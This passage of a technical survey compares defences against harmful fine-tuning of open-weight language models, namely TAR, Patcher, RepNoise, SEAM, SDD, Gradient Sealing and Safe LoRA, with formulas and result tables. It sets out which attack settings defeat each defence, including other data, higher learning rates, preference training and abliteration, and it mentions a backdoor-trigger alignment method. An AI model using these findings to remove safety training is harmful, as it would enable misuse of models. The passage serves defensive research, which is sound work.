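L_retain = ordinary language-modelling loss + ‖h_θ(x) − h_θ₀(x)‖²

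Here x is harmless text, h is the model's activations, and θ₀ is the weights at the start of the second phase. The term limits the damage but does not prevent it. On biosecurity, raising λ_TR from 1 to 4 lowered the model's post-attack accuracy on hazardous knowledge from 39.9% to 35.2%, but it also lowered accuracy on other subjects from 62.5% to 54.7%.

### What TAR resisted, and what it cost

Tamirisa and colleagues attacked the biosecurity version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct in 26 ways and the other two versions in 24, mostly with 500 steps of full-parameter fine-tuning. The table gives accuracy on four-option multiple-choice questions, where guessing would score 25%. RMU is an older method for removing hazardous knowledge.

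| Accuracy on Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Biosecurity | Chemical security | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous topic, original model | 70.5% | 47.8% | 46.4% |
| Hazardous topic, RMU after attack | 64.9% | 46.0% | 42.2% |
| Hazardous topic, TAR before attack | 28.1% | 28.4% | 23.6% |
| Hazardous topic, TAR after attack | 35.2% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| Other subjects, original model | 67.3% | 68.2% | 68.2% |
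| Other subjects, TAR before attack | 54.7% | 56.5% | 60.7% |

The attacks restored nearly all the knowledge that RMU had suppressed, but little of what TAR had suppressed. TAR also lowered scores on other subjects by an average of 10.6 points, far more than circuit breakers or latent adversarial training did on similar tests. Hossain and colleagues later measured an even larger loss in a released TAR model, which scored about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro, compared with 0.45 for the original.

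TAR withstood attacks with many more steps than the ones simulated in training. In one 1,000-step attack the attacker's loss never fell below 7, while the same attack undid a different unlearning method in fewer than 20 steps. Simulating longer attacks during training also made the protection last longer. TAR was less consistent against unfamiliar kinds of attack. All the simulated attacks used full-parameter fine-tuning, and protection against LoRA varied. One attack that had broken an early version recovered 58.7% accuracy, which fell to 29.7% once Tamirisa and colleagues added a short version of it to the training. This shows that developers can reduce a weakness once it has been discovered, but not before.

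The results for refusals were much weaker. After tampering, jailbreaks succeeded against the TAR model 63.9% of the time, compared with 72.5% for the original Llama-3 and 84.8% for the model with circuit breakers. Before tampering, TAR had raised the jailbreak success rate from 14.7% to 31.4% and lowered the MT-Bench conversation score from 8.1 to 6.3. Tamirisa and colleagues say that resistance before tampering was not their priority. But most people who use an open-weight model never tamper with it, and for them this version would be less safe and less useful than the original.

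When TAR kept hazardous knowledge suppressed during an attack, the attacked model usually lost its other abilities too. This doesn't matter to the defender, but an honest user whose data contains some of the blocked material could damage their model in the same way. Harmless fine-tuning did work in a test on economics texts, which raised the biosecurity model's accuracy on economics from 59.7% to 64.7% and its accuracy on hazardous questions only from 28.1% to 30.1%.

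TAR's claimed resistance extends to hundreds of fine-tuning steps, not thousands. After the first release, Tamirisa and colleagues discovered that the training data they had treated as harmless contained a significant amount of the blocked material, and that a software bug had made the test attacks reuse data orders from training. They corrected both problems and retrained the models. At 500 steps the protection held in nearly all the attacks, regardless of data order. At 1,000 steps it varied from run to run, as Qi, Wei and colleagues had found in an outside test. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise puts the limit of the best tamper-resistant unlearning methods at several hundred steps when outsiders attack them.

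### Patcher's attack vectors

TAR repeats its simulated attacks for every update to the original weights, so longer attacks require much more compute. Patcher, introduced in June 2026, runs a longer attack once and uses the result many times. It works in 15 rounds, each with an attack stage and a defence stage.

In the attack stage, Patcher fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful answers for 300 steps, changing every weight. It then subtracts the original weights from the attacked ones. The difference, δ, is the *attack vector*, with one number for each weight. If the attack moves a weight from 0.50 to 0.53, that weight's entry in δ is 0.03.

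The defence stage keeps δ fixed for 1,000 training steps and minimises

α L(θ + δ) + (1 − α) L(θ)

where L is the ordinary loss on safe answers to harmful requests. The first part trains the model to refuse even after someone has shifted its weights by δ, and the second trains it to refuse as released. Suppose the loss is 0.2 at θ and 1.8 at θ + δ. With α = 0.5 the total is 1.0. If training changes these losses to 0.3 and 0.5, the total falls to 0.4, so the model accepts slightly worse behaviour now for much better behaviour after the attack. A larger α gave more protection, but at α = 1 the model sometimes produced incoherent text. Patcher's developers settled on 0.5.

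The attack vector stays the same while θ changes, so it gradually goes out of date. If training moves the weight in the example from 0.50 to 0.48, Patcher tests it at 0.51, although a fresh attack might have moved it somewhere else. But because Patcher reuses the vector, the 15 rounds need only 4,500 attack steps for 15,000 defence steps, whereas running a new 64-step attack before every defence step would take 960,000.

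Patcher took 2.25 hours to train, compared with 1.00 hours for ordinary safety training, 2.50 for TAR and 3.32 for Booster. It used 44 gigabytes of memory, compared with 71 for TAR. A parallel version runs both stages at once on separate processors, which cuts the time to 1.55 hours but raises total memory use to 91 gigabytes.

Simulated attacks of 50 steps gave poor protection. Protection improved quickly as the attacks grew to 300 steps and then levelled off, perhaps because a long simulated attack increasingly fits its own data and becomes less like a real attack.

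### The two propositions

The Patcher paper supports the long attacks and the reuse of δ with two mathematical results. Both concern the relative error of the defender's gradient, which is the distance between the approximate and exact gradients divided by the length of the exact gradient.

The proposition on attack length gives the limit

error ≤ η [M₋ T_test + M₊ G (T_test − T_train)] + smaller terms

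η is the learning rate, T_train is the number of simulated attack steps, and T_test is the number in the real attack. M₋ and M₊ bound how sharply the gradients of the harmful and safe losses can change, and G bounds the size of the attack gradient relative to the defence gradient. A longer simulated attack shrinks the second term by bringing T_train closer to T_test. The first term remains even if the two lengths match, because it comes from the same first-order approximation that TAR uses.

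The limit may be too loose to be useful in practice. With a learning rate of 0.00001 and a real attack of 2,000 steps, η T_test is 0.02, so the first term reaches 1 if M₋ is 50. That equals the relative error from estimating the gradient as zero, which would mean never updating the model.

The proposition on reuse concerns an attack vector that is k defence steps old:

error ≤ B + η² M₋ M₊ T k + smaller terms

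T is the length of the attack, and B is the error from the first-order shortcut, which does not depend on k. With η = 0.00001, T = 300, k = 1,000 and both M₋ and M₊ equal to 10, B is about 0.03 and reuse adds only 0.003. If both are 100, B is about 0.35 and reuse adds another 0.3. Reuse therefore adds little error as long as the gradients change slowly.

Both results limit the error in each update, but even a perfect gradient does not guarantee that training will find weights that withstand fine-tuning. The proofs also assume plain gradient descent with a small learning rate, while the experiments used AdamW, a more complicated optimiser. Finally, the proofs assume that the real attacker minimises the same loss as the simulated one, which a defender cannot count on.

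The experiments on reuse are more informative. When the developers used each attack vector for 200 steps, attacks succeeded on 8.8% of requests from AdvBench, a standard set of harmful instructions. The rate was 11.0% with 500 steps and 18.2% with the 1,000 steps used in the main experiments. Increasing reuse from 200 to 500 steps therefore weakened the defence only slightly, but increasing it to 1,000 roughly doubled the attack success rate compared with 200 steps.

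### Five defences under full-parameter fine-tuning

The Patcher paper tested five kinds of safety training, including Vaccine and Booster, against an attacker who changes every weight instead of using LoRA. Each defence was applied to Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open-weight model that had received basic instruction-following training without any refusals. The attacker then fine-tuned each defended model for 2,000 steps on 200 harmful examples from the BeaverTails dataset and 800 mathematics problems.

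The table shows the attack success rate on three tests, averaged over five runs. HEx-PHI is the policy test from the 2023 fine-tuning experiments.

| Defence | AdvBench | BeaverTails | HEx-PHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training | 56.0% | 38.8% | 58.6% |
| Vaccine | 72.6% | 48.5% | 71.7% |
| Booster | 57.4% | 43.4% | 63.9% |
| TAR | 91.2% | 79.6% | 93.5% |
| Patcher | 18.2% | 18.1% | 26.5% |

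Patcher was the only special defence that did better than ordinary safety training. Its developers report reductions of 67.5%, 53.4% and 54.8% relative to ordinary training (top row), or 37.8, 20.7 and 32.1 percentage points.

The set-up probably contributed to TAR's poor result. The comparison deliberately started with a model that had no safeguard, whereas TAR's developers start with one that already has a safeguard. It also gave TAR only 250 updates to the original weights, though the TAR refusal model had needed only 100. On Llama-3-8B, the researchers ran out of memory and used the released TAR model instead. That model averaged 73.9% over the three tests, slightly better than the 76.8% for ordinary safety training.

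Patcher also helped on larger models, but less. It lowered the average attack success rate over the three tests from 54.4% to 28.2% on Qwen3-4B, and from 76.8% to 46.0% on Llama-3-8B, where the attack still worked almost half the time.

All these figures come from one judge, the language model Qwen3-Max, which graded answers from 1 to 5. Only a 5 counted as harmful. The developers repeated the main BeaverTails experiment with four other judges, and the gap became much smaller:

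| Judge | Ordinary safety training | Patcher |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 51.1% | 20.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 21.6% | 16.9% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 21.4% | 15.7% |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 13.5% | 10.2% |
| GLM-5.2 | 15.5% | 11.5% |

Patcher led with every judge, which its developers take as support for their conclusion. But its lead was 30 points with Qwen3-Max and only 3 to 6 with the others, which is not much more than the variation between Patcher's runs.

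A human check gives some reason to trust Qwen3-Max's judgements. A student labelled 650 answers and marked 137 as harmful, while Qwen3-Max marked 139. However, the two often disagreed about which answers were harmful, and similar totals do not show that Qwen3-Max treats all defences alike. We can be fairly confident that Patcher did better than ordinary training in this test, but the size of the improvement is uncertain.

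### Other data and other attackers

Patcher's simulated attacks and the main test attack used different examples from the same dataset, BeaverTails. When the test attack used harmful examples from Toxic-DPO instead, attack success on AdvBench was 76.1% after ordinary safety training and 71.4% with Patcher, so almost all the benefit on that test disappeared. Across the three tests, the average relative reduction in attack success was 19.8% with Toxic-DPO data and 36.9% with PKU-SafeRLHF data. An attacker can choose any data, so the weak Toxic-DPO result is probably a better guide to an open-weight model's safety than the headline figures.

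Patcher's benefit also depended on the settings and method of the attack. At a higher learning rate, attacks succeeded 64.4% of the time on average with Patcher and 79.9% with ordinary training. When the attacker used preference training to favour harmful answers over refusals, Patcher made almost no difference. In one version, the average attack success rate was 44.6% with Patcher and 46.8% with ordinary training. In another, Patcher did slightly worse, at 42.1% against 40.7%. Patcher's developers suggest simulating several kinds of attack during training, as TAR does with different data and learning rates.

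Results with LoRA depended almost entirely on the learning rate. At 0.00001, the rate used in the main comparison, a rank-32 LoRA attack succeeded only 1.3% of the time against a model with ordinary safety training. At five times that rate, it succeeded 67.5% of the time against that model and 61.0% of the time against one trained with Patcher. A defence can therefore appear to withstand LoRA when the attack was too weak to test it.

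The evidence on usefulness is favourable but limited. After fine-tuning on a mix of harmful data and the instruction dataset Alpaca, the Patcher model scored 41.9% on MMLU, compared with 35.7% after ordinary training. With programming data in place of Alpaca, the scores were 29.8% and 26.0%. Guessing would give about 25%, so these models had little knowledge to lose. The Patcher model followed instructions at least as well as the ordinary one, but worse than TAR. None of these tests measures over-refusal.

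Patcher also unexpectedly gave some protection against jailbreaks, which its training never includes. Jailbreak text found by gradient search succeeded 15.0% of the time against models trained with Patcher, compared with 53.5% after ordinary safety training and 47.0% after latent adversarial training (LAT). Prompts refined by another language model succeeded 53.5% of the time with Patcher, 55.0% with LAT and 95.5% with ordinary training. The developers suggest one possible explanation, that a model that keeps refusing when its weights shift may also be less sensitive to shifts in its activations.

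### Attacks that simply continue

Zloczower and colleagues argue that defences that simulate a short attack, including TAR and Booster, may fail against a longer one, because enough further training moves the model beyond the region the defence prepared it for. They tested six defences, including Vaccine and Booster but not TAR or Patcher, by continuing an ordinary harmful fine-tuning run for three passes through the data. In every run, the model was more harmful at the end than at release, although some runs also damaged its abilities.

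In Patcher's own results, its advantage over ordinary training stayed about the same as the attack took more steps through a fixed set of examples, which suggests that 300 simulated steps can protect against considerably longer attacks. But the protection weakened as the attacker's dataset grew. The standard attack on Patcher showed the model 200 harmful examples eight times each, or about 1,600 in total. The attack by Zloczower and colleagues used 9,000 harmful examples three times each, or 27,000 in total, and no harmless ones. The two attacks are not directly comparable, because Zloczower and colleagues used LoRA rather than full-parameter fine-tuning, but the difference in scale shows that an attacker with the weights could train on far more harmful data than Patcher's standard attack did.

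## Representation noising and self-destructing models: making harmful training fail

Patcher trains a model to keep refusing after an attack, but the ability to write harmful answers stays in the weights, and enough further training may bring it out. Other defences try to make the harmful training itself fail. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes methods that keep a model's outputs safe from those that reduce how much harmful information an attacker can recover. Representation noising is in the second group and tries to remove the information that harmful fine-tuning would build on. In self-destructing models, learning to give harmful answers ruins the model's general abilities. Both are alignment-stage defences designed mainly for open-weight models.

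### Turning harmful activations into noise

Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, started from evidence that ordinary safety training leaves a model's representations of harmful text in place and only routes around them. Their method, RepNoise, minimises

L_harmless + α L_noise − β L_harmful

L_harmless is the ordinary loss on harmless text, which preserves the model's abilities. L_harmful is the same loss on harmful answers, and training raises it because of the minus sign. L_noise measures how much the activations on harmful text differ from Gaussian noise. The constants α and β set the relative weights of the terms.

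Raising the loss on harmful answers is not enough, because a model can do this by changing only its last few layers. The earlier layers still encode what a harmful request is about, so an attacker only has to repair the last few. The noise term is meant to remove that information. For example, if one activation is centred on 3 for requests about poison and on −3 for requests about fraud, later layers can use it to tell the two topics apart. If the activation follows the same bell curve around 0 for both, nothing computed from it alone can depend on the topic.

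In practice, RepNoise compares a sample of harmful activations with a sample of noise. This only requires the batch as a whole to resemble noise, so each text can still have its own recognisable activation. The measurements suggest that RepNoise removed only some of the information that distinguishes harmful text. Afterwards, a simple classifier using the activations was significantly worse at recognising harmful text, but harmful and harmless text still separated along one of the two main directions in the last layer.

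Rosati and colleagues attacked Llama-2-7B-Chat with harmful question-and-answer pairs from BeaverTails. The table shows the average harmfulness score, from 0 to 1, that a classifier gave the model's answers.

| Defence | Before attack | 1,000 examples, learning rate 0.00003 | 10,000 examples, learning rate 0.00003 | 10,000 examples, learning rate 0.00008 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | 0.47 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
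| More refusal training | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Vaccine (ρ = 10) | 0.05 | 0.28 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| RepNoise without the noise term | 0.05 | 0.26 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| RepNoise | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

The noise term provided nearly all of the protection. The defence reduced ordinary performance only slightly, with accuracy on MMLU falling from 46% to 45%. The protected model also learned five harmless tasks, such as turning tables into sentences, just as well as the original model.

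RepNoise still worked when the attack used categories of harm left out of its training, with harmfulness scores of 0.14 or less, but those examples came from the same dataset. The defence could fail against attacks that used a different dataset (HEx-PHI), higher learning rates or more data. Harmless training may also weaken it. After the model had learned one of the five harmless tasks, the weakest attack raised its harmfulness score to 0.27 instead of 0.08.

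### How many layers have to change

Rosati and colleagues believe the defence works because it reaches deep into the network. To test this, they repeated the training with some of the model's 32 layers frozen. With the first ten or so frozen, the defence gave no protection, and harmfulness after the attacks was 0.72 to 0.73. With the middle layers frozen, it withstood the weakest attack (0.13) but not a larger dataset (0.55) or a higher learning rate (0.56). Freezing layers 20 to 31 made almost no difference.

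These results suggest that the early and middle layers matter, but not that every layer must change, since the last third can apparently stay as it was. One result doesn't fit this pattern, because freezing only the last layer raised harmfulness under the larger dataset to 0.67, while freezing the last twelve layers, which include it, gave 0.13. The method is sensitive to its settings, so chance differences between runs may explain this.

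Rosati and colleagues define resistance as the number of training steps an attacker needs, so a defence can succeed by delaying the attacker without stopping them. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) later proved a limit on a broad class of defences that slow training, including a new one of their own. An attacker who knows enough about the defence can restore fast learning by making the model larger, and the extra size grows only linearly.

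### From blocked tasks to self-destruction

The term "self-destructing model" predates today's chatbots. In *Self-Destructing Models*, Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022) wanted a released model to be no more useful for a harmful task than one with random weights, so that an attacker would gain nothing by starting from it. They tried this on BERT-tiny, a very small language model, using short professional biographies with the pronouns made neutral. The model had to remain good at identifying a person's profession but become hard to train to identify their gender.

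Their method simulates the attacker's fine-tuning inside the training loop, as TAR later did on a larger scale. Simulating 16 steps was enough that an attacker who could try 50 combinations of settings, with up to 1,000 training steps each, did only about as well as with a random model. Removing gender information without simulating fine-tuning had no apparent effect on the attack.

The 2022 model did not really destroy itself, since training it for the blocked task was only as hard as starting afresh. Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, went further with SEAM, which makes harmful training damage everything else the model can do. Its central loss is the cosine between two gradients:

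self-destructive loss = (g_harm · g_ok) / (‖g_harm‖ ‖g_ok‖)

Here g_harm is the gradient on harmful answers and g_ok the gradient on harmless ones. SEAM's training pushes the cosine towards −1, where the gradients point in opposite directions. An attacker's step with learning rate η changes the harmless loss by about −η g_harm · g_ok. Suppose η is 0.01, g_harm is (1, 2) and g_ok is (2, 1). The product is 4, so the attacker's step lowers the harmless loss by 0.04 and the model gets slightly better at ordinary tasks. If SEAM has reversed g_harm to (−1, −2), the same step raises the harmless loss by 0.04, and the damage adds up over hundreds of steps. Likewise, training on harmless answers should move the model away from harmful ones.

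SEAM adds two more losses. One raises the loss on harmful answers, so an attacker needs more training steps and damages the model more in the process. The other trains the model to refuse. SEAM estimates the gradient of the cosine by shifting the weights slightly and measuring how the two gradients change, which avoids computing second derivatives.

Wang and colleagues attacked Llama-2-7B with 1,000 harmful examples for 250 steps and averaged the results over 20 runs. Ability is the average score on four standard tests, where guessing scores roughly 25%. The original model scored 51.6%, and the model with SEAM scored 50.8% before any attack.

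| Learning rate of the attack | Harmfulness, no defence | Harmfulness, SEAM | Ability, no defence | Ability, SEAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00002 | 47.3% | 2.6% | 51.7% | 47.9% |
| 0.00005 | 77.5% | 3.1% | 50.6% | 42.7% |
| 0.00008 | 80.4% | 5.5% | 49.7% | 39.3% |
| 0.0001 | 78.8% | 0.2% | 49.8% | 25.8% |
| 0.0002 | 79.5% | 0.0% | 50.2% | 26.6% |

The SEAM model kept refusing under weak attacks and produced strings of disconnected words under strong ones. When the researchers left out the self-destructive loss, attacks no longer reduced the model's ability. After harmless fine-tuning, SEAM did about as well as the original model, scoring 94.4% on film reviews against the original's 94.0%, and 17.3% on school mathematics against 18.8%.

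Wang and colleagues count a model as compromised if its harmfulness exceeds 10% while its ability stays above 30%. None of their main attacks on Llama-2 achieved this, but some others did. One attack left the 3-billion-weight Llama-3 model with 17.5% harmfulness and 40.4% ability, and another left the 8-billion-weight model with 12.6% and 35.5%. On Llama-2, an attack using kinds of harm absent from SEAM's training reached 11.7% harmfulness with ability almost intact at 49.7%. These models were still much less harmful than undefended ones under the same attacks.

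An attacker can also train on harmless text at the same time to preserve the model's abilities. As the weight on harmless text increased, harmfulness rose from 3.1% to 9.4% and ability from 42.7% to 44.6%. The test stopped there, just below the researchers' threshold. SEAM also protects only against training. Abliteration, which edits out the refusal signal, still succeeded 98% of the time.

### Answering with something else

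Self-Degraded Defense (SDD) needs no special loss. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on harmful requests paired with well-written answers to unrelated questions. For example, a request for help with cyberbullying might get a short biography of J. K. Rowling. They used a text-similarity check to find and replace any relevant answers. They reasoned that an attacker who trains the model to prefer harmful answers also trains it away from the good writing it would otherwise produce, which should damage its writing in general.

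This reasoning is incomplete because the attack makes the biography less likely as an answer to a question about bullying, but not necessarily as an answer to a question about the author. The accompanying theorem proves that general damage can occur under certain conditions, but not that real language models meet those conditions.

In experiments, harmful fine-tuning did damage models protected by SDD. After Llama-2-7B-Chat was fine-tuned on 100 harmful examples, 80.0% of its answers got the top grade for harm without SDD and 0% did with it. The SDD model's MMLU score fell from 47.0% to 29.3% after harmful training but rose to 49.1% after training on ordinary conversations. SDD was weaker on the base version of Llama-2, which has had no safety training, and 18.1% of answers got the top grade after the same attack. Hossain and colleagues partly reproduced the effect. They found that SDD protected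 against a 10-example attack and that the model lost ability after 50 or 100 examples, though their figures did not exactly match the original results.

An SDD model gives strange, irrelevant answers to harmful requests even if nobody attacks it. Chen and colleagues also made a version that refuses first and then gives the irrelevant answer. They acknowledge that people don't normally decline a request this way.

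### Gradient Sealing

RepNoise, SEAM and SDD mostly deal with harmful behaviour that a model could already produce. A developer might also want to stop a released model from learning things it has never known, such as private facts about particular people. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (Li, Wang and colleagues, September 2026) describes a method for this.

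The method works on gates, units inside each layer that control how strongly a signal passes through. In Llama and Qwen models, a gate with input u computes u / (1 + e⁻ᵘ). The gradient for the gate's weights includes the slope of this function as a factor. The slope is 0.5 at u = 0, about −0.05 at u = −4 and about −0.001 at u = −9, so when a gate's input is very negative, its weights change very slowly.

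Gradient Sealing first fine-tunes a temporary copy of the model on examples of the forbidden subject and records which gates' inputs rise. It discards the copy, returns to the original weights and minimises

L_suppress + λₛ L_seal + λᵣ L_retain, where L_seal = average of ReLU(u − τ)²

L_suppress makes forbidden answers less likely, and L_retain preserves ordinary behaviour. L_seal applies only to the selected gates, and averages the square of how far each gate's input exceeds a negative threshold, τ. If τ is −4, a gate with an input of −1 adds 3² = 9 to the average, and a gate with an input of −5 adds nothing. In three of the models, the method sealed 5% of the gates in two or four layers.

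Li and colleagues tested prevention with TOFU, a dataset about invented authors. The models had already been trained on 180 of these authors, and the attacker trained them on 200 questions and answers about 20 others. The defender had either different questions about the same 20 authors or, less realistically, the attacker's exact file. The table shows how much of the forbidden answers the models could reproduce after five passes through the attacker's data.

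| Model | No defence | Sealed, different questions | Sealed, same questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.3% | 12.4% | 8.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 19.4% | 19.9% | 9.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.6% | 18.0% | 8.9% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 6.7% | 4.4% | 3.1% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 26.4% | 21.8% | 9.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 90.9% | 92.9% | 45.1% |

In the realistic case, sealing helped modestly on four models and not at all on the other two, including the largest. Li and colleagues point out that their method came first or second in 34 of 36 comparisons, but these were only with other defences. On Llama-3.1-8B, an attacker who had to keep 90% of the model's ordinary performance could reach 86.2% with sealing, compared with 53.7% without any defence. This may be because the sealed model kept its ordinary abilities for longer during the attack.

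The method looks better at keeping existing knowledge suppressed. After an attack on Zephyr-7B, accuracy on hazardous biology questions was 34.1% with sealing and 65.4% without a defence. But the older method RMU did almost as well, at 34.8%. In the TAR experiments, attacks had restored nearly all the knowledge RMU suppressed in Llama-3-8B, so the attack on Zephyr, which used at most 150 steps and a low learning rate, was probably too mild to separate good defences from weak ones.

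Measurements inside Qwen3.5-2B show why the protection is limited. Sealing reduced the average slope of the selected gates by 23% on the attacker's text, and ten passes of harmful training undid about 70% of that reduction. The advantage over the same method without the seal also shrank, from 1.2 percentage points at release to 0.4. Each figure comes from a single run. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on the defender's examples using the same gates as the attacker's, and that it does not cover attackers with unlimited computing power.

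### Knowledge with both harmful and harmless uses

These defences all assume that harmful training affects a model differently from harmless training. SEAM makes the assumption explicit, because it needs two gradients that it can make point in opposing directions. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) offers some support for the assumption. It argues that different kinds of harmful answers depend on the same parts of the model, and tests models with those parts pruned. After fine-tuning on the harmless Dolly dataset, pruning lowered Llama-3.1-8B's StrongREJECT score from 0.30 to 0.04. The benefit was much smaller on Qwen2.5-32B, whose score fell from 0.22 to 0.15.

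That evidence concerns a model's willingness to give harmful answers. It is harder to block harmful uses of knowledge without also blocking legitimate ones. A gradient depends on the text and the current weights, not on the user's purpose, so a page of toxicology produces the same gradient whether the user is training a tutor for medical students or planning a poisoning. A defence that blocks one use therefore blocks both. Even the gender task of 2022 has a legitimate use, since someone checking a hiring system for bias may need to know which biographies are about women. Henderson and colleagues recognised that choosing what to block involves value judgements, and that the developer has to make them before release.

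Wang and colleagues ran two tests that come close to this problem. In the first, they fine-tuned the SEAM model on 2,000 sensitive but harmless requests. Its ability rose slightly, from 50.8% to 52.4%, and wrong refusals fell from 16% to 8%. In the second, they trained it on medical and psychological exam questions, and it scored 51.8%, compared with 51.2% for the original model. But the first test used LoRA, which hardly triggered the collapse in their other experiments even with harmful data, leaving ability at about 48%. The exam questions were probably too far from anything dangerous to trigger it. A more demanding test would use full-parameter fine-tuning on, say, virology papers.

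Gradient Sealing somewhat affected even unrelated text. It reduced the slopes of the selected gates by 11% on ordinary inputs, about half the reduction on forbidden ones. The sealed models could still learn economics, ending with almost the same loss as the undefended ones, though economics is an easy case.

### When the trap goes off by mistake

As with TAR, an honest user whose data contains some harmful text could damage their model. With SEAM, this risk seems small at moderate settings. When a fifth of an otherwise harmless dataset was harmful, ability stayed at 50.8% and harmfulness reached only 9.5%, compared with 76.6% for the undefended model. *CTRAP* (2025) describes a related defence, which trains a model to collapse into repeating a fixed token after harmful updates. With mixed data, the model still collapsed, but more gradually than with purely harmful data.

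Further training is unlikely to restore a collapsed model. Wang and colleagues trained a collapsed SEAM model on 10,000 harmless examples for 50 passes, and its ability rose only from 24.5% to 25.5%. A user who kept the original weights can start again, but loses the time and money spent on the run. They would also have to find and remove whatever caused the collapse, or use another model if that was the material they needed.

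Partial damage may be worse for an honest user because it is easy to miss. In the weakest attack on SEAM, the model's ability fell by about three percentage points, but it still wrote normally. A user whose data had the same effect might never test for the loss, or might blame their own training.

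## Safe LoRA: limiting the directions in which weights may move

*Safe LoRA* (Hsu, Lin and colleagues, 2024) proposes a defence that a fine-tuning service, or a customer who wants a safe model, can apply after LoRA fine-tuning. It checks which way each weight matrix has moved and corrects those that moved in a suspicious direction. This is gentler than building a self-destructing model, which is meant for attackers whose training nobody supervises. Safe LoRA needs no extra data or training, but someone who holds open weights can skip it.

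### The alignment matrix and the similarity test

Many developers publish both a chat model and its base version, from before the instruction and safety training. For each weight matrix, Safe LoRA subtracts the base version from the chat model:

V = aligned weights − unaligned weights

Hsu and colleagues call V the *alignment matrix*. It contains everything the developer's later training changed, so it reflects instruction-following as well as safety. If there is no public base model, a provider can make an unaligned model by fine-tuning the chat model on harmful data. In their test, V computed from either model gave nearly the same results.

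The customer's training produces an update ΔW for each matrix. Safe LoRA multiplies it by a matrix C, built from V, and measures how far this changes its direction:

similarity = ⟨ΔW, CΔW⟩ / (‖ΔW‖ ‖CΔW‖)

This is the cosine from the circuit-breaker loss, applied to whole matrices. The angle brackets mean multiplying matching entries and summing the results. If the similarity is below a threshold τ, CΔW replaces the update ΔW; otherwise, the update stays the same. Instead of using a threshold, a provider can replace a fixed number of updates, starting with the least similar.

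There are two versions of C, where Vᵀ is V with its rows and columns swapped:

exact: C = V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ

fast: C = VVᵀ / ‖V‖

The exact version is the standard formula for projecting onto the space spanned by V's columns. It took 2.17 seconds to compute, compared with 0.0086 seconds for the fast version, which Hsu and colleagues used in their main experiments.

### A two-by-two example

Suppose V is diag(3, 1), the matrix with 3 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Its norm is √(3² + 1²) = 3.16, so the fast version of C is diag(9, 1) / 3.16, or about diag(2.85, 0.32). If the only non-zero column of the update is (1, 1), multiplying it by C gives (2.85, 0.32). The similarity is (2.85 + 0.32) / (1.41 × 2.86) = 0.78. Safe LoRA would keep the original update if τ were 0.35 and replace it if τ were 0.8.

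The exact version behaves quite differently. V is square and invertible here, so the formula simplifies:

V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ = V V⁻¹ (Vᵀ)⁻¹ Vᵀ = I

The identity matrix I leaves every update unchanged, so the similarity is always 1 and no update falls below the threshold. The same is true of any invertible square V.

This undermines Hsu and colleagues' geometric explanation, in which V defines a safety subspace and the corrected update lies where that subspace meets the low-rank solutions to the customer's task. The matrices they adapted in Llama-2-7B are square, and the difference between two trained square matrices is normally invertible. The columns of an invertible matrix span the whole space, so no direction lies outside the subspace and the exact projection should be the identity matrix. Yet they report that the exact version reduced harmfulness almost as much as the fast one, which an identity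 matrix could not do. Rounding errors in inverting a nearly singular matrix might explain the result.

The fast version isn't a projection either, since applying it twice gives a different result from applying it once. It strengthens the directions in which alignment changed the weights most, relative to the others, and changes the size of the update. The multipliers it applies to these directions add up to ‖V‖, so for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix they average ‖V‖ / 4,096. If alignment had changed every weight by 0.001, ‖V‖ would be about 4.1 and the average multiplier about 0.001. Replacing an update with its transformed version would nearly delete it unless it lay along the few strongest directions of V.

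The test also ignores sign. In the example, the update diag(−3, 0) would undo the largest part of the alignment, but it scores a perfect 1 because C only stretches it. A subspace contains both a direction and its reverse, so an update that stays inside the subspace may still reduce safety.

### The 2024 results

Hsu and colleagues fine-tuned models on three datasets: 100 harmful examples, 1,000 dialogue summaries mixed with the same 100 harmful examples, and about 50,000 harmless instructions from Alpaca. They compared Safe LoRA with two defences that add examples to the training data. SafeInstr adds harmful requests paired with safe answers. Backdoor Enhanced Alignment (BEA) adds similar examples that contain a secret trigger, and the provider later puts this trigger in the prompt to bring out refusals.

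Each cell below gives the harmfulness score, which GPT-4 assigned on a scale from 1 to 5, followed by usefulness. Usefulness is the MT-Bench score out of 10 for the harmful and Alpaca data, and the word overlap with reference summaries for the mixed data.

| Data and model | No defence | SafeInstr | BEA | Safe LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, Llama-2-7B-Chat | 4.66; 4.54 | 1.06; 5.74 | 1.20; 5.87 | 1.06; 6.34 |
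| Harmful, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 4.64; 5.85 | 1.11; 5.82 | 1.31; 6.89 | 1.10; 5.05 |
| Mixed, Llama-2-7B-Chat | 2.63; 50.7% | 1.32; 50.2% | 1.48; 49.9% | 1.30; 49.8% |
| Mixed, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 1.65; 49.4% | 1.24; 48.9% | 1.29; 50.0% | 1.27; 49.0% |
| Mixed, Gemma | 3.80; 50.0% | 3.39; 50.5% | 2.82; 49.3% | 2.21; 46.5% |
| Alpaca, Llama-2-7B-Chat | 2.25; 5.06 | 2.04; 5.64 | 2.56; 5.37 | 1.09; 5.62 |

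The results on purely harmful data are the least informative, though they look the most impressive. Safe LoRA replaced every update in that test, and the repaired Llama-2 was almost indistinguishable from the original, which had a harmfulness score of 1.06 and an MT-Bench score of 6.31. One would expect this if replacement nearly deletes an update. The customer's data contained nothing worth learning, so the provider could have done as well by discarding the fine-tuned model and using the original.

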